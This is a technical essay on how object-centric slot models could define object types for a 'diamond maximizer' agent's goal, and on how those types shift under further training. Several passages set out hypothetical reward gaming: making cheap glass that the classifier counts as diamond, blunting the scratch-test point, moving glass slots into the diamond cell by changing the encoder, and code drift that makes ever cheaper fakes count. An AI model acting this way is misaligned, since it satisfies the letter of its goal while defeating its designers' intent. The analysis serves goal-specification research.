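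The algorithm printed in *CTRL-O* can't separate three diamonds by starting three slots from "diamond". The query becomes the starting value, so the three slots start out identical. Swapping two of them changes nothing, and slot attention reorders its results in the same way as its starting slots, so the final slots must also be identical, with equal shares of every patch. The count would be three whether the scene had one diamond, two or ten, because it only measures how many times somebody typed the word.

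(The main text describes the query as something added to a slot. If that slot is a random draw, the three would differ, but the language loss still wouldn't reward them for choosing different diamonds, because all three could match "diamond" with the same stone.)

A single query might instead collect all the diamonds in one slot. One of the phrases Didolkar and colleagues used, "Trees lining the street", is a query of this kind. They don't measure what happens when a singular name fits several objects.

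The evidence is more direct for the Neural Slot Interpreter, which Dedhia and Jha themselves describe as biased towards classes over individual objects. Several descriptions can go to the same slot, and in one COCO picture a slot received several bowls and a spoon. The rise in overlap with classes, from 26.5 to 32.1, also suggests this bias.

They also have what may be the best answer to the counting problem, which is to count the objects described in the slots rather than the slots themselves. An extra network takes each finished slot and lists the objects in it, up to eight per slot on COCO, each with a category, a box and a confidence. It is trained to output "no object" for unused places in the list, and a final step removes boxes that overlap too much. It listed several doughnuts from a single slot. A diamond goal could count the listed diamonds above some confidence cut-off, and it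 wouldn't matter much whether three diamonds occupied three slots or one. But the type would then come from an object detector trained on labels, with the slots serving only as its input.

### The query inside the slot

A slot that starts from the word "diamond" may still encode that word after its final update. A type classifier could then classify the slot as a diamond based on that word, regardless of what the slot had attended to.

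Something like this happened in training. Didolkar and colleagues compare phrases with patch features rather than with the slots, because the slots already contain the phrases and would match them trivially. This wasn't enough for the version trained on language alone. With the object centres removed from the contrastive loss, the model learned to satisfy the loss from the phrase, and its representations collapsed. *CTRL-O* calls this leakage. Didolkar and colleagues fixed it by taking both sides of the comparison from CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures and their captions, so that the phrase used to initialise the slot was no longer the target.

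CTRL-O's slots contain more than their names. An image generator given a caption and the slots for the objects in it produced pictures that resembled the originals more closely than those of a standard generator given only the caption (a similarity of 0.78 against 0.71). Part of the gain might come from the slot-based generator's extra training on COCO, but the slots also carried over the look of a particular bus or laptop, which a name alone could not specify.

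Both the scene and the query can affect a slot, so a designer needs to know which one a classifier is using. One test is to run the same picture of glass with the queries "diamond" and "glass" and check whether the classifier's answer changes when the mask stays the same. Classifying the image features under the mask instead of the slot would be safer still. The Neural Slot Interpreter avoids the problem because it computes its slots without any label at test time.

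### What comes with a name

Using a name saves the designer from searching for a code, but other people's use of the word then determines what counts as an instance. Words are ambiguous. Dedhia and Jha give the example of "apple", which could mean the fruit, the company or any round object. "Diamond" can mean a gemstone, a shape, a suit of cards or a baseball field, so a model that learned the word from sports photographs might maximise baseball fields instead of gemstones.

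The available labels also limit which object types a network can learn from them. The COCO descriptions give an object's category and location but not its material, so a glass vase and a clay one are both "vase". The categories for MOVi-C, a dataset of scanned household objects, include "Consumer Goods", "Toys" and "None". CLEVRTex does label the material of its textured solids, but the cube labelled as a brick wall only has a picture of bricks on its surface, so a network that learns "brick" or "marble" from such labels has learned a surface pattern.

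Networks tend to favour surface appearance. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image classifier that relied on texture over shape and misclassified an object once it was given the texture of elephant skin. Diamond and glass differ less in texture or shape than in what they're made of. CLIP, which the language-only version of CTRL-O depends on, may also be poor at distinguishing them, since Dedhia and Jha found it weak on properties beyond an object's basic category.

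The language-only version of CTRL-O correctly told "the ancient building" from "the new building" in one picture. A photo doesn't record a building's age, so the model must have relied on what old buildings usually look like, and a new building in an old style would presumably pass as ancient. Similarly, people who write captions call the stone in a ring a "diamond" when it looks like one, so an agent that maximised diamonds in their sense could do very well with cut glass.

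A designer could label the stones by hand after a laboratory test and add the labels to the descriptions, as the Neural Slot Interpreter allows. The labels would then distinguish the stones by material, but the slots could do so only if the image features also differed between materials.

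## Types defined by how objects behave

Clustering slots by appearance won't separate a diamond from a piece of cut glass that looks the same to a camera, but the two behave differently. A hardened steel point scratches glass but leaves no mark on a diamond, and a diamond draws heat from a warm probe much faster than glass does. A designer could therefore define a slot type by behaviour, so that two objects share a type if they move in the same way or respond in the same way to the agent's actions.

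### SCOFF and its schemata

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Object Files and Schemata*, describe SCOFF, a network that stores each object's state separately from the rules for how objects behave. Each object has an "object file", a slot that persists from frame to frame and records properties such as position and velocity. All the files share a small set of rules, called "schemata". In Pac-Man, for example, each ghost would have its own file but would follow one of two shared schemata, depending on whether it was in its normal state or scared.

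Each schema $j$ is a set of weights $\theta_j$ for a GRU, the kind of small recurrent network that updates slots in slot attention. At every step, the files first compete for regions of the picture, much as slots do. File $k$ now has an old state $h_k$ and a new input $z_k$, and SCOFF tries every schema on it:

$$\hat h_{k,j}=\mathrm{GRU}_{\theta_j}(z_k,\,h_k)$$

It then scores each result against the old state and keeps the one with the highest score:

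$$i_k=\arg\max_j\big(q(h_k)\cdot\kappa(\hat h_{k,j})+\gamma_j\big)$$

Here $q$ and $\kappa$ are learned linear maps and $\gamma_j$ is random noise. If three schemata score 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 with the noise included, the file takes the first one's update and discards the other two. Finally, the files exchange information.

The number $i_k$ could serve as a type label. Any number of files can use the same schema at once, so a second diamond doesn't cause the problem it causes with MetaSlot's mask.

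In the simplest test, a single ball accelerated, moved at a constant speed or wandered at random. After about five frames, SCOFF consistently used a different schema for each kind of motion. In another test, the ball could switch between horizontal and vertical motion, and SCOFF switched schemata when it did. Markers in the picture showed which motion applied, and SCOFF had to learn to detect them. So the network can choose a schema by appearance, even though the schema describes behaviour. If two stones look the same and nothing has yet happened to either, SCOFF has no basis for giving them different schemata.

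The label also changes from step to step. A ghost's schema number changes when it becomes scared, even though it is still the same kind of object. In videos of several bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues expected the schemata to stand for collisions, straight-line motion, contact with walls and passing behind a screen. These are kinds of event, and every ball takes part in all of them. A schema came closer to representing a kind of object in a maze game, where one of the four schemata became active when a key was in view. But that model had only one object file for everything the agent saw, so the schema described the agent's situation rather than the key.

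### Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms

A scratch involves two objects, the stone and the steel point. SCOFF's schemata update one file at a time, and information from the other files arrives only after the update. Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues (2023), in *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms*, change this. Their model, RSM, starts from slots that a pretrained network has already extracted from video. It computes a summary $c$ of all the slots over the last few frames and then updates the slots in turn. For slot $s_i$, a small network $\psi$ scores $M$ "mechanisms", and the chosen mechanism $g_k$ predicts how the slot will change:

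$$k=\arg\max_m\,\psi_m(c,s_i),\qquad s_i\leftarrow s_i+g_k(c,s_i)$$

As in SCOFF, the choice includes some noise. RSM recomputes the summary before each slot's turn, so a ball that has just moved can affect which mechanism the next ball gets.

What the mechanisms do is clearest in PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the player places a red ball so that two other objects touch once everything has fallen and rolled. Nguyen and colleagues used five mechanisms and worked out their roles afterwards from when each was active. One handled collisions, one sideways motion, one falling and one objects at rest, while the fifth had no recognisable role. In a single puzzle, the green ball collided with the red one, fell and then moved sideways, so it had at least three labels within ten steps. A diamond, a piece of glass and the table they sit on would all have the label for objects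 at rest most of the time.

RSM scored 82.9 on puzzles built from the same templates as its training puzzles, on a measure that rewards solving them in few attempts. The next best model scored 80.5. RSM's lead was much larger on unfamiliar templates, at 57.4 against 48.4. SlotFormer scored 76.4 on the familiar templates, but Nguyen and colleagues say this is 5.6 points below its published result. RSM beats that published result by less than one point. The results on unfamiliar templates are better evidence that shared rules of behaviour carry over to new scenes.

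Another test is more relevant to types. In the training videos, every blue object was a floor that never moved. Nguyen and colleagues then showed RSM a blue ball, and it predicted that the ball would move as red and green balls do, although the predicted ball was somewhat distorted. If RSM had typed objects by colour, it would have predicted that the ball would stay still. The evidence is a few pictures. RSM could also have relied on the ball's shape, which can be the same for different types of object, such as a diamond and a piece of glass of the same colour.

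In both models the designer chooses the number of rules before training. SCOFF seems to work well even when that number is too high. When Goyal and colleagues gave it ten schemata, it used only three or four and predicted about as well as before. RSM was more sensitive, and its scores fell and varied more when it had too many or too few mechanisms. Making each mechanism larger also caused problems. With five or seven layers, one mechanism could handle everything moderately well, and RSM tended to choose it for every slot, which leaves no types. Both models learn by predicting what comes next, so if scratches are rare in the training videos, a separate rule for them would improve the predictions very little. I would not expect either model to learn one unless someone made sure the videos contained plenty of scratching.

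### Types from the effects of actions

A more stable label would describe how an object responds when the agent does something to it. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022), in *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, define types this way. Their agent has a fixed list of skills, such as picking something up or opening a door. It tries them at random and records what state each object ends up in. Let $E_o(i)$ be the set of effects that skill $o$ can have on object $i$, which is empty if the skill never changes that object. Objects $i$ and $j$ have the same type if

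$$E_o(i)=E_o(j)\quad\text{for every skill } o$$

For example, the skill of opening a door can change either of two doors from closed to open but has no effect on a block, so the doors form one type and the block another. The agent estimates each effect from data as a probability distribution. Two estimates never match exactly, so the agent treats two effects as equal when they differ by less than some threshold.

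James and colleagues first tried this on Blocks World, a standard planning problem in which a hand stacks blocks. With three blocks, the agent found two types, the hand and the blocks. It could then replace 30 rules about particular blocks with 6 general ones.

The second environment was a crafting game with 23 objects and four skills (walking to something, picking it up, placing it and crafting). After 20 episodes of random actions, the agent had six types:

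| Type | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent |
| 1 | Objects it can pick up and use for crafting |
| 2 | Objects it can pick up but does not use for crafting |
| 3 | The three workshops |
| 4 | Objects it can craft |
| 5 | The bridge, the only object it can place |

None of these types is a material such as grass or iron, although the programmers designed the objects with materials in mind. If the goal were to collect as much gold as possible, gold would probably share a type with other crafting materials. Type 2 exists only because the agent never saw certain objects used for crafting in those 20 episodes. A type can therefore reflect what the agent hasn't tried yet, as well as what an object is like.

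The workshops show a different limitation. They share a type because no skill changes any of them, yet the bridge can only be made at one particular workshop. Under this definition, an object's type depends only on what happens to that object. A diamond's ability to scratch glass would not count towards its type, because the effect is on the glass. James and colleagues acknowledge that the definition leaves out interactions between several objects.

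The third environment was the video game Minecraft, where the agent had to open doors, break blocks of gold and redstone, craft a clock and open a chest. The shortest successful plan used 28 skills. A chest and a door clearly had different types, because the agent could open and close the door with a skill that did nothing to the chest. James and colleagues then gave the agent five such tasks in random order, each with the objects in different places. As it saw more tasks, it could reuse more of its rules and needed fewer trials to learn the next one. A shorter account, *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022), describes the rule for breaking a gold block. The block must be whole, and the agent must stand in front of it at a certain location. Only the location has to be relearned in a new task.

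In Minecraft, however, the agent recorded each object's state as a small greyscale picture compressed to 40 numbers, so an effect was a change in how something looked. A scratch too fine to alter those numbers would not count as an effect, and two materials that broke in the same way but looked different afterwards might well be given separate types. James and colleagues also assume that the agent can already tell where one object ends and the next begins, which would not hold if a slot model split one diamond across two slots.

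### Recent world models

I have found no world model from 2025 or 2026 that sorts slots into types by how they respond to actions. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler and colleagues) doesn't group slots that respond alike. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) gives its agent the items and their attributes from the start. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026), one shared transformer predicts every slot. The agent's decision-making networks learn from the reward to separate objects that matter for the task from those that don't. For a diamond goal that would be circular, because the reward already has to identify the diamonds.

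Other models use behaviour for a different purpose or record too little of it. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) finds objects by checking which regions move together across many predicted futures. This could separate a diamond from its ring, but it would not group diamonds from different scenes. *SCOUT* (2026) predicts only whether and how far each rigid object moves and keeps the rest of its description fixed, so a scratch has no effect in such a model.

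Research on hidden physical properties is more relevant. Vision-only methods often struggle with mass and friction, according to *PhyPush* (2026), whereas pushing an object reveals them. *IMPULSE* (2026) lists two benchmarks, ComPhy and Physion++, that require a model to infer such properties from how objects interact.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation that comes close to the case of diamond and glass. A robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Tan and colleagues trained several world models on it and checked whether a simple linear function could read each property from the model's internal state. The score is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. For stiffness, a model that received touch signals as input but did not have to predict them scored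 about 0. A model that had to predict touch without receiving it scored 0.43, and one that did both scored 0.50. By analogy, giving the agent a scratch sensor may not be enough to put hardness into its slots. It may also have to predict what the sensor will report. (These models had one internal state for the whole scene, so the result may not carry over to slots exactly.)

Tan and colleagues also found that a model can encode a property without using it correctly. In one model, the linear function recovered drag almost perfectly from objects gliding freely, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide further. Similarly, a type classifier could identify a stone as glass while the planner, using the same slots, predicted that it would survive a scratch, so a designer would have to test both the classifier and the planner's predictions.

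### With and without a scratch test

Suppose an agent has four clear stones of the same size and cut: a diamond, a sapphire, a piece of glass and a moissanite (a gem made of silicon carbide). It can pick them up and put them down, and it records only where they end up. All four behave the same way, so they share a type. A goal attached to that type rewards glass as much as diamond, and the agent will make whichever is easier to make.

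| Skills available | Types |
|---|---|
| Picking up and putting down | All four stones together |
| Also scratching with steel | Glass; diamond, sapphire and moissanite |
| Also touching with a warm probe | Glass; sapphire; diamond and moissanite |

Scratching removes the glass, and a suitable heat probe removes the sapphire. Moissanite passes both tests, because it is very hard and conducts heat well enough to fool many ordinary diamond testers. Weighing stones of known volume would separate it, since diamond is denser. If $T$ is the set of tests and $d$ is a stone that the designer knows to be a diamond, the type classifier is

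$$c(s)=\prod_{o\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[E_o(s)\approx E_o(d)\big]$$

Adding a test can remove stones from the type but never adds any. This is an advantage over classifying by appearance, because a designer who discovers a new imitation can look for a test that excludes it.

A diamond passes the scratch test when the steel point leaves no scratch. The point also leaves no scratch if it misses the stone or has become blunt, so an agent that maximises $U$ could wear down the point and then count every piece of glass as a diamond. Trying the point on a known piece of glass before each test would catch this, provided that the agent couldn't replace that piece with something harder.

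The agent could use its world model to imagine scratching an untested stone, but the prediction can only draw on what the slot already contains, which for a new stone is mostly its appearance. *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity* (2017) describes a similar earlier robot system by Ugur and colleagues, which first learns the effects of actions on objects and then learns to predict an object's category from how it looks. This saves a lot of testing when appearance is a good guide, but with diamond and glass it brings back the original problem. If untested stones count as diamonds whenever they look like them, the agent does best by making glass and never scratching it. Counting only stones that have passed the tests removes that incentive, but then every stone has to be tested. The slot must also stay on the same stone afterwards, or a diamond's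 result could be assigned to a piece of glass.

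## What further training does to codes and clusters

Once a designer has found a slot type, they store a reference to it, such as code 17, cluster 4 or a small classifier trained on finished slots. That reference fits the model as it was then. If the agent keeps learning, code 17 can come to mean something else even if the model still reconstructs pictures just as well, because reconstruction leaves much about the slots undetermined.

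### What reconstruction determines

A representation is identifiable if the data and the training objective allow only one solution, apart from harmless differences. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved what they believe is the first identifiability result for slots. They assume that an unknown, smooth and invertible function renders every scene from true slots $z_1,\dots,z_K$, one per object. Two more assumptions define what counts as an object.

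Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when slot $k$ changes, then

$$I_k(z)\cap I_j(z)=\varnothing\quad\text{for } k\neq j$$

An object is irreducible if its pixels cannot be divided into two groups that share no information. The test counts how many independent numbers affect each group and how many affect the whole. Suppose three numbers affect each half of a stone, but only four affect the whole stone. The halves share two numbers, position and colour, so they belong together. If six numbers affected the whole, the halves would share none, and the "stone" would be two objects.

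Under these assumptions, any model that reconstructs perfectly and has a compositional decoder of its own must have learned slots of the form

$$\hat z_j=h_k(z_k)$$

where each true slot $k$ has its own learned slot $j$, and $h_k$ is some smooth, invertible function. The proof is by contradiction. A learned slot with pieces of two objects would need all the information behind both pieces, and the learned slots together have only as many numbers as the scene requires. Some of the information would have to go into another slot, and then two slots would affect the same pixel.

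The theorem guarantees a diamond its own slot but barely constrains where in slot space that slot will be, because the function $h_k$ can stretch and bend the space in any smooth way. Two models can both satisfy the theorem while diamonds form a compact clump in one and a long curved ribbon in the other, and a clustering algorithm might well treat these differently.

Diamonds also fit the assumptions badly, because a pixel on a transparent stone shows some of the table behind it and so depends on two slots. Brady and colleagues say that translucency and reflection break compositionality, as do the edges where one object hides another.

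Another assumption is that learned slots are no larger than the true ones, but trained models usually violate it. In one experiment, five properties described each object, but each slot had 16 numbers. The models seem to have used the extra numbers to store information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. This matters for a stored classifier, which could have learned to recognise diamonds partly from traces of the gold beside them. Reconstruction doesn't depend on those traces, so nothing in training keeps them the same.

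Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, proved a tighter result by making assumptions about the slots as well. Their method gives each slot a spread as well as a mean, so that the slots of one picture form a Gaussian mixture, and it pools the mixtures from all the pictures into one. The decoder has to be piecewise affine, as networks with some common activation functions are, and different slots must, roughly speaking, produce different pictures. Two models that fit the data equally well can then differ only in the order of their slots and in one affine map:

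$$s'=sH+c$$

with the same matrix $H$ and shift $c$ for every slot.

An affine map between two models' slots keeps flat boundaries flat, so if a flat boundary separates diamonds from glass in one model, some flat boundary also separates them in the other. But a codebook assigns each slot to its nearest code, and an affine map can change which code is nearest. Suppose the diamond code is at (1, 0) and the glass code is at (0, 1). A slot at (0.8, 0.7) counts as diamond, because its squared distances to the two codes are 0.53 and 0.73. Now suppose a second model doubles the second component of every slot, and its decoder halves that component again before drawing. The codes are then at (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the slot is at (0.8, 1.4), with squared distances of 2.00 and 1.00. The same stone in the same picture now counts as glass, even though the codes were transformed in the same way as the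 slots.

A type built from blocks has another weakness, because the theorem Gandhi and colleagues proved for LinSlot does not fix the order of the blocks. Material could be in block 3 after one training run and in block 5 after another. The theorem does rule out blocks that mix attributes by counting clusters, since a block that combined one attribute with five clusters and another with four would need twenty clusters.

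### How closely two runs agree

Kori and colleagues tested their prediction in an artificial world with five kinds of object, each a cloud of points in the plane. Every example contained three of the five kinds. They trained the model five times, and each run recovered the same arrangement of clusters, but rotated, shifted, skewed or flipped. To score agreement, they matched up the slots across runs, fitted the best affine map between them and measured the correlation, which averaged 0.93 (1 would be perfect).

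Agreement between runs was much lower on pictures of simple rendered scenes:

| Model | CLEVR | Objects Room |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Slot attention with a decoder that draws all slots jointly | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Probabilistic slot attention, best version in this comparison | 0.66 | 0.71 |

With a transformer as its decoder, probabilistic slot attention reached 0.73 on CLEVR.

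For a goal that relies on a stored code, these figures overstate stability because they allow for the best affine correction, which a stored code doesn't get. Comparing runs from different random starts has the opposite effect. An agent that continues training starts from its present weights, so its slots should move less, at least at first. The scores also average over every component of a slot, so they don't show whether a direction that separates diamond from glass is among the most stable or the least stable.

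### Slots that move away from a stored classifier

In the simplest failure, the encoder changes and the classifier doesn't. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, call this encoder drift and measure it by running the same pictures through the encoder at two points in training:

$$D_t=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1d\big\lVert E_{\theta_t}(x)-E_{\theta_{t-\Delta}}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]}$$

Here $E_{\theta_t}(x)$ is the encoder's output at step $t$, $d$ is its number of components, and $\Delta$ is the interval between the two measurements. The encoder produces one vector for each image patch and has no slots, but the formula would also work for slots once someone had matched them up.

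Drift also affects objects that are absent from the current training pictures. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026), which also deals with codebooks, writes the change for any picture $x_j$ as

$$\Delta E(x_j)=J(x_j)\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the latest change in the weights and $J(x_j)$ measures how sensitive the output for $x_j$ is to them. Since all pictures go through the same weights, an hour of training on cups can move the slots for diamonds.

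A small move can be enough to change a slot's type. If the code for diamond is at (1, 0) and the code for glass is at (0, 1), the boundary between them is the line where the two components are equal. A diamond whose slot is at (0.6, 0.5) is classified correctly, but if training moves the slot to (0.6, 0.61), the diamond counts as glass.

Lu and colleagues also measured how often such crossings happen, using what they call assignment churn. This is the share of patches whose nearest code changes between two measurements:

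$$\text{Churn}_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1[k_t(x)\neq k_{t-\Delta}(x)]\big]$$

They trained models with the encoder's learning rate set between a tenth and ten times its normal value. In an unprotected model, higher learning rates increased drift and churn, most codes fell out of use, and the reconstructions became very poor. In a second version with two safeguards that keep codes in use, drift and churn still rose with the learning rate, but almost all the codes stayed in use and the reconstructions stayed about as good as before.

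That second result is more worrying for a goal. A designer who monitored only picture quality and the number of codes in use would not notice that patches kept changing codes. This is harmless for an image compressor, because the decoder learns the new assignments along with the encoder, but nothing updates a goal written as "code 17" when the assignments change.

Another of their experiments is close to what a designer would do after clustering. They trained an ordinary autoencoder until it stopped improving, ran k-means on its outputs to get a well-placed codebook, and then continued training with the codebook in use. The encoder kept changing, and codes still fell out of use. So starting from good clusters didn't keep the codebook stable, though inserting the codebook may itself have caused some of the change in the encoder.

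*Online Learned Continual Compression with Adaptive Quantization Modules* (2019) measures drift through the decoder instead. *Online Learned Continual Compression with Adaptive Quantization Modules* (2019) concerns a compressor that learns from a stream of images and stores the earlier ones as codes. Its measure takes a stored representation $z$ of an image $x$, decodes it with the current weights and compares the result with the original:

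$$\text{Drift}_t(z)=\text{error}\big(\text{Decode}(\theta_t;z),\,x\big)$$

A designer could save the slot of a known diamond and decode it again every few thousand training steps. If the decoded picture no longer resembled the diamond, slot space would have shifted a lot. The check would probably miss a shift from 0.5 to 0.61, which barely changes the picture but is enough to change the code.

### Codes that follow the wrong objects

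Codes can move too. MetaSlot, the model that uses a codebook to remove duplicate slots, updates its prototypes with a moving average. At each training step, Liu and colleagues shift prototype $e_k$ towards $c_k$, the average of the current batch's slots for that prototype:

$$e_k\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,e_k+\eta\,c_k$$

If $\eta$ is 0.01, a code moves 63% of the way to a stationary average in a hundred steps. This helps against drift, because code 17 will follow the slots for diamonds if they move slowly enough and diamonds keep appearing.

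But the code follows whatever is in its cell, including mistakes, so each mistake that the agent exploits makes more mistakes possible. Suppose some cheap glass has slots at (0.6, 0.4), which is inside the diamond cell. An agent that maximises diamonds makes a great deal of this glass, which then fills its training pictures. The average for the diamond cell moves to about (0.6, 0.4), and the code moves with it. If the glass code stays at (0, 1), the diamond cell expands to include every slot whose second component exceeds the first by less than 0.4. A slot at (0.4, 0.7), which used to be clearly glass, now counts as diamond, so the agent can use still cheaper glass.

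### Following code 17 through a reset

MetaSlot also reuses codes. If no slot has selected a prototype for a set period, it treats the prototype as dead and overwrites it:

$$e_k\leftarrow\tilde c$$

where $\tilde c$ is the slot in the current batch that is least similar, by angle, to all the active prototypes.

Suppose code 17 stands for diamond and the agent trains in a kitchen for some weeks. No slot selects code 17 for a set period, so MetaSlot replaces it with the least familiar slot in the current batch. Liu and colleagues use batches of 32 images, with seven slots each on COCO, so there are at most 224 candidates, and the least familiar might represent a copper fish kettle. Code 17 would then stand for fish kettles, and an agent whose goal is to maximise code 17 would make them. When diamonds reappeared, they would get the nearest code, perhaps the one for glass.

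None of this would trigger an error message, because code 17 still exists and is in regular use. Perplexity, the usual measure of codebook usage, would probably have improved. Rare types are most at risk, and diamonds are rare in most training pictures.

A designer could exempt code 17 from the reset, but then it would stay where it was while the slots for diamonds moved. Lu and colleagues describe how this gap can keep growing. A code that falls behind is matched to fewer slots (patches, in their case), so it gets fewer updates and falls further behind. The remaining codes fit the encoder's outputs less well, and the larger errors disturb the encoder more. In an ordinary model with 65,536 codes, only about 900 (1.4%) were still in use at the end.

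Their remedy is to update nearby codes as well as the winner. Each code gets a weight that falls with its squared distance from the current vector:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-d_l/\tau}}$$

and each code other than the winner moves towards the vector in proportion to its weight. This raised the share of codes in use to 99.1%. For the diamond goal, though, it could do harm. If the training pictures contain glass but no diamonds, the diamond code gets pulled towards the glass. For a piece of glass at (0.1, 0.9), with only the two codes and $\tau=1$, the diamond code's weight is about 17%.

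*Beyond Stationarity* proposes a more promising remedy. It keeps the original codes unchanged and passes them all through one learned function $P_\phi$, so that an update for one code moves every other code too. Code 17 would then move even in the kitchen. But it might not move in the same direction as the slots for diamonds, because the function learns only from the objects that are present.

### A new code between diamond and glass

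A type can also change when neither its code nor its slots have moved. Suppose the diamond code is at (1, 0) and the glass code is at (0, 1). A slot at (0.6, 0.5) counts as diamond because its squared distance is 0.41 from the diamond code and 0.61 from the glass code. If a third code appears at (0.5, 0.5), its squared distance from the slot is only 0.01, so the slot is assigned to the new code and the goal no longer covers that diamond.

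Many other diamonds also stop counting as diamond. Before the change, a slot counted as diamond whenever its first component was larger than its second, but now the first has to be larger by more than 0.5. The new cell is a strip on both sides of the old boundary, so it contains the least typical diamonds together with the least typical glass, and a goal can't include one without the other.

A new code could come from enlarging the codebook, adding a type for some other stone, or MetaSlot's reset. Liu and colleagues don't specify how they combine a slot's similarities to the different prototypes, but if only the closest prototype counts, a slot at (0.5, 0.5) is a strong candidate for the replacement because it is 45 degrees from both codes.

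A fairly easy remedy is to define the type by distance from the diamond code alone. If every slot within 0.7 of (1, 0) counts as diamond, the slot at (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.64 away, counts whatever other codes exist. However, this definition protects the type no better against drift.

### Clustering the slots again

Clusters found after training stay fixed, but after enough further training they no longer fit the slots, and the designer will want to run the clustering algorithm again. The new cluster numbers have no connection with the old ones. K-means can number its clusters differently even on the same slots if it starts from different centres.

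If further training only renumbered the clusters, the designer could easily undo the change by checking which new cluster contains the old cluster's members. Splits and merges are harder to undo. Suppose old cluster 4 held 100 diamonds, old cluster 9 held 100 pieces of glass, and the designer clusters the same 200 objects again after more training.

| | New cluster 1 | New cluster 3 | New cluster 7 |
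|---|---|---|---|
| Old cluster 4 (diamonds) | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Old cluster 9 (glass) | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The best one-to-one matching links cluster 4 with cluster 1 and cluster 9 with cluster 7. A goal that follows this matching loses 40 diamonds. A goal that refers to both clusters 1 and 7 includes all the diamonds, but also 70 pieces of glass.

More data can cause such changes even if the encoder is fixed. If HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is 20, a dozen yellow diamonds can't form their own cluster, but forty may. Clusters can also merge when new objects fill the gap between them. Diamonds and glass might be well separated until the agent meets a lot of moissanite, whose slots could connect the two clusters.

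Probabilistic slot attention still requires someone to group slots into types, even though its theorem is about a mixture of Gaussians. The pooled mixture has one component for every slot of every picture, so 1,000 pictures with three slots each give 3,000 components. The theorem doesn't provide a way to group these components into types.

A designer could keep the old cluster centres and assign each new slot to the nearest one. The cluster numbers would stay the same, but the centres would be in the wrong place if further training had shifted the encoder's outputs.

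### Freezing the slot encoder

If the encoder and codebook stay fixed, a given slot always gets the same code. Some agents already use a frozen encoder. COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trains its slot encoder on pictures collected by acting at random, then keeps the encoder fixed while learning its task. Its world model learns to predict the slots that the encoder will produce, so those predictions would also have been harder to learn if the encoder had kept changing.

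In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2025) argue against this. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm and also starts with an encoder trained on random behaviour. Random movements rarely lift a block off the table, so the training data include very few lifted blocks, even though a successful agent will lift them. In their examples, a frozen encoder's reconstruction of the block dissolves as the arm lifts it, while an encoder that keeps training reconstructs it accurately.

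The same objection is stronger for a diamond maximizer, because it would try to produce scenes that random behaviour almost never produces, such as a room full of diamonds. If the frozen encoder fails to represent the diamonds in those scenes, keeping code 17 perfectly stable does not help.

It isn't clear how often freezing causes this failure. Mosbach and colleagues support their argument with example reconstructions, which don't show how much the agent's success depends on adapting the encoder. For a block-lifting task, COMET used a frozen DINOSAUR encoder, which uses pretrained image features and may cope better with unfamiliar positions. Early in training, COMET had a higher average score than its competitors, which included SOLD on three control tasks. But COMET and SOLD differ in many other ways, including how they plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

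SOLD can adapt its encoder safely because its reward predictor, which estimates reward from the slots, keeps training on rewards from the simulator. When the slots drift, the predictor can learn their new positions from those rewards. A diamond maximizer lacks this correction, because its reward comes from the type classifier itself and no simulator reports the true number of diamonds.

SOLD also takes a useful precaution by having the losses for its reward predictor, critic and actor each adjust only their own network, not the encoder. If training on the diamond goal could change the encoder, it could raise $U$ by moving the slots for glass into the diamond cell, which would be much easier than making diamonds.

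### Freezing late, or freezing only part

Lu and colleagues first train the encoder and codebook together, then freeze the encoder once the distance between its outputs and their codes hasn't fallen for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The codebook and decoder then adapt to the fixed encoder, and a last stage makes the pictures more realistic. The full procedure gave a Fréchet inception distance of 2.10, against 2.24 for the first stage alone, so late freezing didn't harm picture quality. The codes can still move after the encoder is frozen, so a designer should choose code 17 only at the end of training. The frozen encoder also can't learn about anything the agent encounters later, which is the same problem freezing causes in SOLD.

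The continual compressor, by contrast, freezes its codebook once compression is satisfactory and lets the encoder and decoder go on learning, because its moving average alone did not control drift well enough. Freezing the codebook prevents resets and new boundaries. This works for storing images because the decoder can learn to decode the fixed codes. It only partly solves the problem for a goal, because the encoder can still come to map diamonds to a different cell.

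Another option is to separate the codes that recognise objects from what the agent learns about those objects. In 2022, Träuble and colleagues proposed a layer called a discrete key-value bottleneck. Kori and colleagues, who drew on it for CoSA's dictionary, say that it was tested on robustness and on data that don't all come from one distribution. In this kind of design, the encoder's output is matched to the nearest key, and the rest of the network uses the value stored with that key. A designer could freeze the encoder and the keys and train only the values. The agent could then learn that diamonds are heavier than it thought, or sell for less, by changing the value for key 17, while the same slots kept selecting that key.

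This protects the type only if new knowledge can be stored in the values. If the agent has to learn a distinction that the keys don't make, such as between diamond and a new imitation that selects the same key, changing the values won't help. The designer would have to add a key, which redraws the boundaries, or retrain the encoder, which moves the slots.

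## New scenes and unfamiliar objects with the weights held fixed

Even with the slot encoder and codebook frozen, the same diamond doesn't always get the same slot. It looks different on camera under a yellow lamp or half hidden behind a mug, so its slot changes too.

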